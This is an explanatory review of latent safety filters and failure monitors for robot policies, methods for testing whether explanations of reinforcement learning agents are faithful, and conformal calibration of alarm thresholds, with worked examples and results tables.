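| Yanked, sweets still inside | 0.5 | It spills whatever the robot does | −1 | −0.85 |
| Spilled | −1 | It stays spilled | −1 | −1 |

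Suppose the robot is holding the bag level and its policy proposes to yank it. The next state has a positive margin, so the classifier alone would allow the action. But that state's safety value is −0.85, so the filter blocks the action and the backup policy keeps the bag level.

The discount is there for a mathematical reason. Without it, the equation for the level bag is W = min{0.8, max(W, −1)}, and every number from −1 to 0.8 solves it. With it, 0.8 is the only solution. The drawback, as with a safety critic, is that distant harm counts for less. If the yanked bag took n steps to spill, with a margin of 0.5 throughout, its discounted value would be

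W = 0.5 − 1.5γⁿ.

With γ = 0.9, W is positive from n = 11 onwards, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would miss a spill that is certain to happen 11 steps ahead. A threshold of 0.3 would catch it up to 19 steps ahead. Raising γ to 0.98 has a larger effect, since W then stays negative for spills up to 54 steps ahead.

### Fewer toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a task simple enough to solve exactly. The filter predicted from images whether a crash was avoidable with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter given the car's exact position. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter's backup policy avoided it in 240 cases, and the other filter's did so in 246.

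In the block-lifting task, the latent safety filter reduced the reinforcement learning agent's topples from 18 to 10 in 50 runs, and the agent completed the other 40. The strict filter described earlier, which used a SQRL-type safety critic in the same world model, allowed 14 topples and left 2 runs unfinished when set to be more lenient.

On the real arm, the filter cut spills by the badly trained imitation policy from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. Unfiltered runs often lost about 85% of the bag, while three of the four filtered spills lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The well-trained policy still spilled only one sweet with the filter on, so the filter did not interfere with it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but only slowed a side-to-side movement.

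### Predicting risk without a backup policy

*ReAP*, a runtime monitor published in October 2026, also predicts the result of a proposed action. It estimates the risk that the task will fail and raises an alarm, but doesn't check whether the robot could still recover. Its tests used three VLAs and another robot policy, Fast-WAM.

The monitor has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector encodes the current image and gives it a risk score. Its training label is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. The predictor takes the encoded image and the next few proposed movements and predicts the encoding that will follow. The detector's final layer then scores this prediction. An alarm goes off if either score exceeds its threshold.

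The main measure, time-weighted accuracy, averages two numbers. The first is the fraction of a failed run that remains when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with a missed failure counted as 0. The second is the fraction of successful runs with no false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm at the first step. The table compares *ReAP* with the best alternative on this measure. RND is a novelty detector trained on successful runs.

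| Policy | Monitor | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | *ReAP* | 0.701 | 0.770 | 33% of the run |
| OpenVLA | *SAFE*, simple | 0.622 | 0.687 | 64% |
| π0 | *ReAP* | 0.780 | 0.865 | 40% |
| π0 | *SAFE*, simple | 0.758 | 0.869 | 38% |
| π0.5 | *ReAP* | 0.701 | 0.785 | 31% |
| π0.5 | RND | 0.667 | 0.733 | 64% |
| Fast-WAM | *ReAP* | 0.651 | 0.779 | 59% |
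| Fast-WAM | *SAFE*, recurrent | 0.578 | 0.636 | 80% |

*ReAP*'s advantage is more in timing than in accuracy. The comparison used a version of *SAFE* retrained with the rising labels. With its original copied labels, the simple version of *SAFE* had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 on OpenVLA, higher than *ReAP*'s, but its first alarm came, on average, 93% of the way through the run.

A vision-language model also marked roughly when each failure began. In the failures that *ReAP* caught, its alarm came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run on OpenVLA and 4.5% on π0. The OpenVLA lead is about 43 steps, but the predictor looks only one step ahead there, so the lead can't come from predicting the failure itself. The detector and predictor have probably learned which situations tend to occur in failed runs. Some early alarms may also be false alarms that happened to come before a failure.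 At one threshold setting, the monitor caught 62 of 75 OpenVLA failures but also raised an alarm in 21 of 75 successful runs. On π0 it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successful runs.

The proposed action improves the predictor's accuracy somewhat. When the researchers gave the trained predictor movements from another run of the same task instead, its time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. Looking further ahead did not help, as scores on π0 stayed between 0.736 and 0.755 for horizons from 1 to 30 steps.

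On a real two-armed robot running π0.5, *ReAP* had the best time-weighted accuracy for stacking plates and picking up cubes, while *SAFE* was slightly better for folding cloth. The predictor added about 14 ms to the policy's 67 ms planning time. The system recorded alarms without acting on them, so the test does not show how many failures it could have prevented. *ReAP* did not transfer well to new tasks. After training on seven simulated tasks, it scored 0.568 on three others, not far above the score of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

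### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A safety filter can't use information that its encoder has discarded. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same encoding, any classifier that relies on the encoding will give them the same output. A filter set to accept very few unsafe actions will then also reject the safe actions it can't distinguish from them.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, proposed a way to measure this problem. Two recorded images almost never have exactly the same encoding, so they sort recorded pairs of encoding and action into groups of similar pairs, called cells. The overlap is the share of safe pairs that are in a cell with at least one unsafe pair. Here is an invented count:

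| Cell | Safe pairs | Unsafe pairs | Safe pairs counted in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 20 |

The overlap is 50 of the 100 safe pairs, or 50%. Mootz and colleagues proved that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe pairs to avoid accepting any unsafe pair in the data. In this example, the filter must refuse every pair in cells B and C to block all the unsafe pairs, and those cells also contain 50 safe pairs. A filter that refuses only B and C therefore refuses exactly the minimum share.

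One unsafe pair is enough to count a whole cell, so the overlap depends heavily on cell size. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells. A real filter can do better than the overlap suggests, because its classifier can separate pairs within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze. A planner, which uses a world model to search for good actions, steered a ball to a goal. A block stood at a random place in the maze and was visible only in the camera images. The backup policy was to brake. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed. The researchers used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

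| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model's own encoding | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| Safety labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder cut the collision rate to 7%. The other two filters cut it further, to 4% and 1%, largely because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

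The first filter could hardly detect the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that an action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86% of pairs. The block was in the images, but the world model's encoder had dropped it. The first filter still met its 2% target because most hazards involved walls. A filter can therefore have a low average error rate and still be almost unable to detect one kind of hazard, so developers should check each kind separately.

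These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder had a different architecture, so its training labels may not explain the whole difference. The encoder also can't recover information missing from the images.

Which general-purpose vision encoder is used may matter less than training on failure labels. On OpenVLA, *ReAP*'s detector had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.654 to 0.672 with encoders that included CLIP and three sizes of DINOv2, and the smallest DINOv2 did as well as the largest. Adding layers trained on failure labels to the largest one raised its score from 0.635 to 0.671. These results are for a failure detector, and a filter with a backup policy may need other details from the images.

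### When the world model is wrong

The world model may predict the wrong outcome even if the encoder keeps everything relevant. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. This error makes the filter too cautious, but treating unsafe states as safe can cause harm.

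Their bag filter, trained only on red Skittles bags, also worked with green and purple ones and on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

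One remedy is to block actions whose results are uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measure how much several learned predictions of the next state disagree. Their filter, UNISafe, switches to the backup policy if the disagreement is too high or the safety value is too low. In training, it treats unfamiliar states as failures, so the backup policy learns to avoid them.

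Like the groups of safety critics mentioned earlier, these predictors may all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed before the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the critic's value differs from its training target. It also failed to detect the change, because both numbers came from the same wrong world model.

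Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, they compute the distance e between the encoding that the world model predicted and the encoding of the new image. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next predicted state:

W_low = min{ W(z) : distance from z to z′ ≤ q }.

Suppose the predicted state has W = 0.40 and the threshold is 0.15. If recent errors are small, the lowest W nearby might be 0.35, and the action goes ahead. If they are large, the search covers a wider area where the lowest W might be 0.05, so the backup policy takes over.

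The radius starts at a fixed maximum because the filter has not yet observed any errors. The filter then sets it to a percentile of the observed errors, with the 80th as the target. The percentile rises by 4 points whenever a new error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 otherwise. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated arm, controlled by an imitation policy, that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. They then changed the timing of the world model's predictions or delayed its images. With either change, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot. Their filter completed the most runs and had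 far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent filter.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recordings of misses and 20 of successful throws with each of four filters. When the recordings contained a sudden jerk, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few misses, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images arrived ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the other filters. The new filter took about 40 ms per step instead of 17 or 18 ms, which is still fast enough for a robot working at 15 steps per second.

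The method has to observe an error before it can become more cautious. If the first wrong prediction comes when the arm yanks an unfamiliar bag, that caution may come too late. The method also can't detect what the encoder discards, because a block missing from both the predicted and the observed encoding causes no error.

Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the errors exceed the radius. With their simulation settings, the limit is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with only 95% probability. They do not claim to guarantee safety.

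### Changing the definition of danger

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure, and changing it normally requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure with an image while the robot is in use. For example, to keep objects out of one corner of a table, the user supplies an image with objects in that corner.

The filter compares the current encoding with the picture's encoding and uses the negative of their similarity as its margin. Each practice run uses a random recorded image as the outcome to avoid, so the backup policy learns to avoid many different outcomes. A threshold on the similarity determines how close the robot may come to the outcome.

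Raw encodings did not work well for this comparison, with a balanced accuracy of 0.755 in a simulated driving task. Agrawal and colleagues raised this to 0.942 by adding a small network trained to make similarity reflect the distance between positions. A filter trained for a single fixed obstacle reached 0.965, so the more flexible method was only slightly less accurate.

They then had a person sweep chocolates across a table with a robot arm, and replayed 30 of these sweeps with the filter on, using various forbidden regions. The chocolates were closer to the region than allowed in fewer than 2% of recorded states. The filter also detected a forbidden region between two others, but three separately trained fixed filters missed it. A stricter threshold made the filter intervene earlier and keep the objects further away.

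The picture must resemble the images used to train the world model. The added network also determines which differences matter. It was trained on object positions, so a user can move the forbidden region but can't expect a picture of a crushed chocolate to make the robot sweep more gently.

### A humanoid that walks around a bin

In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) tested filters on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk to a goal without hitting a blue bin. A simple handwritten controller proposed the speed and turning rate, and a separate walking controller moved the legs. The filter checked only those two values, so it did not need to model the robot's joints. Li compared using a camera, a LiDAR sensor (which measures distances with laser light), and both together.

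Li trained the filters in simulation and then adjusted them with 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control. The table gives the results for ten real set-ups with the bin near the direct path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin in all ten.

| Sensors | Goals reached before adjustment | Collisions before | Goals reached after | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
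| LiDAR | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The camera filter's performance dropped the most in the move from simulation, where it had reached the goal in 72% of runs and collided in 30%. These figures add up to 102%, even though a run with a collision can't count as a success, so small differences in the simulated results mean little.

The filters in the table score the proposed speed and turning rate directly from the current encoding, without a world model. Li also tested versions in which a world model first predicted the next encoding. After adjustment, this gave the camera filter one more success and one fewer collision, and changed neither count for the other two. The world model predicted only one step ahead, which may be enough for a stationary bin.

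Li had trained the filters to treat any distance below 1 metre from an obstacle as a failure. With both sensors and after adjustment, the robot usually avoided a collision, but its closest distance to the centre of the bin still averaged 0.68 metres.

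## Testing whether a module explains the agent

Engineers can judge a safety filter by the harm it prevents, but an explanation needs other tests. When researchers report that an explanation works, they may mean that people like it, that it helps people predict the agent, or that it accurately describes how the agent decides. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people may be convinced by a clear but false reason for Mario's jump, or find a true one too complicated to use.

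| Question | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do people like the explanation? | People rate it | Ratings of another explanation |
| Does it help them predict the agent? | People forecast the agent's actions or name its goal | People who see the agent without the explanation |
| Is it true of how the agent decides? | The experimenter changes the agent or its input and checks whether the explanation and the behaviour change together | Random changes of the same size |

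### Rating a robot's reasons

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested whether people prefer a robot to justify its actions by its chance of success or by a Q-value. They recruited 228 people through a website for paid online tasks, excluded those who finished the survey in under five minutes, and analysed the answers of the other 183.

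Participants saw pictures or videos of four scenarios: a robot on a square island, a robot crossing rooms to a table, an arm sorting objects, and a real Nao humanoid. Each scenario had two actions, and the robot gave a reason for each, chosen at random from two versions. For a move to the right, the robot said either that the action had a Q-value of 0.621 or that it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants then rated how useful the reason was from 0 to 10.

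| Participants | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

People rated their own expertise in machine learning out of 10, with 0 to 2 counting as non-expert and 8 to 10 as expert. Non-experts gave slightly higher ratings to reasons that compared the chosen action with another one, while experts slightly preferred reasons without a comparison.

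The significance tests compare each explanation's average rating with 5, the middle of the scale, instead of with the other explanation's rating, so they don't address the main question. Testing the two explanations directly against each other would hardly change the conclusion for non-experts, whose average ratings of the two differ by 5.6 points. The experts' result does need a direct test, because the difference is only one point and comes from 22 people.

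A bigger limitation is that participants did not have to predict anything. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not perform the tasks and may not have been thinking mainly about usefulness. Ratings also can't show that an explanation is false. Some of the percentages may have come from the formula that converts Q-values, and that formula understates the chance of reaching a distant goal. Participants had no way to notice such an error, so they could have rated a wrong percentage as highly as a correct one.

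Favourable ratings may also fade. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. They liked explanations that compared the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but also reported a higher workload. The paper cautions that these favourable views may partly reflect an effect that usually weakens over time.

### Naming the agent's goal

A test with right and wrong answers can give a very different result from a rating. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four reinforcement learning agents to play Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose which of the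 four goals the agent was pursuing. A hundred people answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
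| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People said they understood the next action described in words almost as well as the video, but the description barely helped them answer correctly. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for understanding, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. Most of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

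The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour. It may have worked simply because people could watch the agent play, and Towers and colleagues did not test this with a group that watched ordinary clips. Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more accurately and gave higher ratings when they saw new explanations of a team of search-and-rescue agents than when they saw a simpler explanation.

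### Judging and predicting game agents

An experimenter can also plant a flaw in an agent and see whether people find it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained two agents to play Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, by imitating an expert agent. One agent saw a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move, and it learned to rely on this hint. The other saw random hints, so it had to learn from the game itself, but the two agents' play looked nearly identical.

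Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents and judged which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and chose again. To make these maps, the researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's scores for its actions changed. The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18.

Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much. The students' comments suggest that the maps mattered, since many said they switched after noticing that the flawed agent attended to the hint pixels. But this flaw was unusually easy to see. A map that highlights an enemy wouldn't show whether the agent has learned that the enemy is dangerous.

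*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) included a group that saw no explanations. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. The 124 participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars divided the agent's expected reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked.

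People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, but their predictions were not consistently better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At some other decisions, where the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group beat guessing. The extra information also took a long time to use. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, yet the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

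The reward bars did reveal a fault that was invisible in the agent's play. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values while still exploring, when random actions sometimes hit its allies. The bars could reveal this fault because they show the numbers the agent adds up to choose its action, so they necessarily reflect how it decides.

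### Does a saliency map depend on the agent?

A saliency map has no such guarantee, so researchers test it by replacing the agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the agent learned.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on reinforcement learning agents for four games, with 1,000 game states each. Most of the five methods passed. The method of Greydanus and colleagues depended too little on the output layer, which turns the network's features into scores for the actions. It calculates the importance of a patch as

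S = ½ × sum over all actions of (score before blurring − score after)².

Suppose an agent scores jumping at 5 and going left at 2, so it jumps. Blurring a cloud leaves the score for jumping at 5 but lowers the score for going left to −2. The cloud then gets an importance of ½ × 4² = 8, although blurring it didn't change the score of the chosen action. When Huber and colleagues counted only changes in the chosen action's score, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer's weights.

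Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the agent. The researchers therefore also hid the whole screen and revealed it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. When random noise hid the pixels, randomly drawn maps did slightly better than every method on two of the games. Two of the methods beat the random maps on those games once they hid pixels in a way better suited to the test, but these versions did no better than random maps when the test used black pixels. A map may therefore show only how the agent reacts to one kind of disturbance.

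Another way to test a saliency map is to change the object it highlights in the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, but further experiments supported only three of them. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. Changing the game is better than blurring pixels because blurring creates images that the agent never saw in training.

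In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker or stronger depending on the direction, so the gap's position affected it. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the strength of an enemy's highlight did not depend on how close the enemy was to the player.

The map also highlighted the displayed score in Amidar. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it did not show which changes would harm the agent's play.

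### Testing a module that reads only frames

Nobody seems to have run these tests on the Super Mario reasoner of Guo and colleagues, which labels the purpose of an action from the difference between two frames. In the weight test, an experimenter would randomise the agent's weights and give the reasoner the same recorded frames. The label and the saliency map would stay the same, because the reasoner doesn't use the agent's weights. Letting the randomised agent play new episodes would change the labels, but only because Mario would move differently.

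A more useful version would randomise the critic, which helped to produce the reasoner's training labels. The experimenter would rescale the random critic's values to the original critic's range, relabel the same recordings and train a second reasoner. If the two reasoners mostly agreed, the labels would depend mainly on the game's reward and the scrolling screen rather than on what the agent had learned to value.

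An experimenter would test the saliency map by removing highlighted objects one at a time and observing the policy. For the frame where an older method's map highlighted a cloud as well as the mushroom, the experimenter would go back a few frames, remove one of the two objects and replay the same button presses, so that the object is missing from all three frames in the policy's input. Suppose the policy normally jumps with probability 0.60. If that probability falls to 0.58 without the mushroom and to 0.35 without the cloud, the cloud mattered more and the reasoner's map did not highlight it.

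One frame is weak evidence, so the experimenter would repeat this on several hundred randomly chosen frames and also remove objects of similar size that neither map highlights. The same approach can test whether the reasoner has correctly labeled the purpose of an action. If its label implies that Mario jumps to collect a coin, he should jump there less often once the coin is gone.

### Controls for probes

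A probe depends on the agent because it reads the agent's activations, but it can also learn to do the task itself, using information that the agent ignores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens in a language model. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word, then gave every word a random label and trained the probes again. The random labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can only memorise them.

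| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The network was no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about the language model. Barez and colleagues point out that when the difference between the real-task and random-label scores is small, the probe may have relied on accidental features. However, the random-label score is a limited check because it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were much worse at learning random labels from a model with random weights.

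For a robot, the main shortcut is elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem in language models, where a probe could score well just by detecting position in the text. The control shuffles labels among examples at the same position. For robots, it would shuffle failure labels among runs of the same task at the same time step. If 8 of the 10 runs still going at step 300 will fail, 8 will still have the failure label after shuffling, but not necessarily the right ones. A probe trained on these labels can learn that step 300 is risky but not which runs will fail. If it has an AUROC of 0.78 and the real probe has 0.85, most of the real probe's performance could come from the task and elapsed time.

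Another control attaches the probe to an untrained copy of the agent's network. Random layers still preserve much of the information in the image, so the probe may succeed there too. Only the probe's improvement over its performance on this copy can come from what the agent learned. A related control gives the probe the raw observation instead of activations.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used the raw observation as a baseline for probes of an agent's activations. The agent had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, by reinforcement learning without a world model. For each square of the board, one linear probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which side, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Each probe had only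 160 parameters and did far better with the agent's activations than with the board. The activations therefore contained a plan that was not easy to read from the board.

Whether the agent uses this plan requires an experiment. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest change to the activations z that raises the output by d is

z′ = z + d w / (w·w).

With w = (3, 4) and d = 5, this adds (0.6, 0.8) to z. If the agent uses the information, its behaviour should change to match the new output. The experimenter should also test a random change of the same size, because any large enough change can alter an agent's behaviour.

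Bush and colleagues found that they could steer this agent by altering the plans in its activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures the effect by how often the agent's action follows the altered plan after an edit. It reports that difficult levels required more precise edits than adding a vector to the activations. An edit that has no effect therefore does not prove that the agent ignores the information, because the edit may be too crude.

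The same experiment would suit the robot progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues. If an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe's estimate of the remaining work rises from 40% to 65%, the robot might repeat a step it has already finished. If even larger edits don't change the robot's behavior, the probe is probably detecting a by-product of the robot's progress, though it could still raise a useful alarm.

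### Scoring a written description

Some modules describe a feature or situation in words, and a fluent description can sound right without being specific. Rogers and colleagues tested their descriptions by having a second model use each one to pick out new clips in which the feature was active. A person could also do this. The clips must come from different runs, because neighbouring frames from the same run look almost identical.

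The control repeats the task with descriptions of other features. In the robot study, these swapped descriptions still scored above chance, so comparing the correct descriptions with an AUROC of 0.5 would overstate how much information they contain about their particular features.

A stricter test would try every description on every feature. With 12 features, the correct description should score higher than the 11 others, which a randomly chosen description would do only one time in 12. The swapped descriptions should come from the same task, because otherwise the word "pot" may be enough to pick out the right clips. Including clips where the feature was inactive at the same stage of the task also helps, since "the arm approaches the pot" may fit both successful and failing runs.

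A high score means the description fits the moments when the feature is active. As with a probe, the experimenter still has to edit the feature to find out whether it affects the robot.

### Do explanations help people intervene?

Predicting an agent's behavior is useful to an operator mainly if it leads to better decisions about when to step in. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but either only accelerated or only braked in the leftmost lane.

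The researchers scored possible summaries of five recorded drives by training a classifier on each summary and measuring how well it predicted the car's actions elsewhere. They then showed each of 160 participants either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. Participants looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Those who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

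The result suggests that what people learn about an agent beforehand can improve their judgement about when to take over. But everyone saw a summary, so the study doesn't show that a summary is better than none. Participants also chose between two paused scenes, whereas a real operator has to notice the problem while the car is moving.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations specifically about safety. The agents steered past obstacles to a goal while an attacker sometimes changed their actions. One explanation gave the expected reward and a safety critic's risk score. Another was a graph that grouped similar situations and showed how the agent moved between them. A third combined the two. Nine groups of 30 participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. They also chose the safer of two agents. The last column averages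 the results for three kinds of safety mechanism.

| Explanation | Correct, unsafe agents | Correct, safe agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk scores | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with scores | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Adding the risk scores to the graph made no difference for unsafe agents and little for safe ones. The study had no group without an explanation. Participants had also watched videos of the agents succeeding or failing, which may have revealed some of the answers.

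Shefin and colleagues also checked how often the graph predicted the agent's action. It was correct 63% of the time for an ordinary agent that was not under attack, but only 32 to 34% of the time for the three agents with safety mechanisms. Participants still answered more questions correctly about those three agents. So people can do well on a comprehension test even when the explanation they are given often mispredicts the agent's actions.

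### Does an alarm need an explanation?

Shefin and colleagues argue that operators must be able to tell whether an agent is behaving correctly or malfunctioning. Operators may ignore a safety system they don't trust, and to trust it they need to be able to ask for the reasons behind its decisions. An explanation can also help a developer find an alarm that works for the wrong reason. For instance, an alarm that mostly recognises difficult tasks may do well in tests but fail once the robot gets a new set of tasks.

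An alarm can be accurate even if nobody understands how it works, and developers can check its accuracy by counting missed failures and false alarms. The safety shield in *xSRL* replaces an action whenever the action's risk score is above a threshold, and it made the attacked agents safer without anyone reading the graph. A humanoid that is about to fall also has to react long before a person could read an explanation.

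A bare signal may help even a person. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers of a simulated automated car had 0.5 to 2.5 seconds to decide whether to take over. They generally agreed that plain beeps raised their attention, and one said the beeps led to faster reactions. These are only self-reports, but the drivers probably could not have used a longer message in that time.

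The reply is convincing for an alarm that triggers an automatic response, provided its tests resemble its actual use. Trust alone is a poor reason to add an explanation, because Towers and colleagues found that people can be confident in explanations that don't help them. The case for an explanation is stronger when a person has time to choose between responses. For example, someone who hears that a robot is failing may need to know whether it has lost its grip or is reaching for the wrong object. A short label for the type of failure could be enough, and developers can check it against what went wrong.

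## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the warnings

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Conformal calibration uses held-out examples to set this threshold so that either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate stays within a chosen limit on average.

### Conformal calibration step by step

Suppose a developer is willing to miss 5% of hazards and has 99 recorded hazards that were not used to train the monitor. A higher score from the monitor means more danger.

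1. Run the monitor on each hazard and record its score.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the permitted miss rate by the number of hazards plus one: 0.05 × 100 = 5.
4. Make the fifth-lowest score the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score reaches it.

This works because, if the next hazard resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order once it is added to the list. The monitor misses the hazard only if its score takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. With N hazards and a permitted miss rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. For a 5% miss rate, k is 0 with fewer than 19 hazards, and only an alarm that always sounds can guarantee that rate.

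This argument holds for any monitor, however inaccurate. One that outputs random numbers would miss only 5% of hazards, because its alarm would sound about 95% of the time whether or not there was danger. A better monitor achieves the same miss rate with fewer false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated warnings for drivers and for a grasping robot in this way. The share of missed hazards stayed within the limit, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm.

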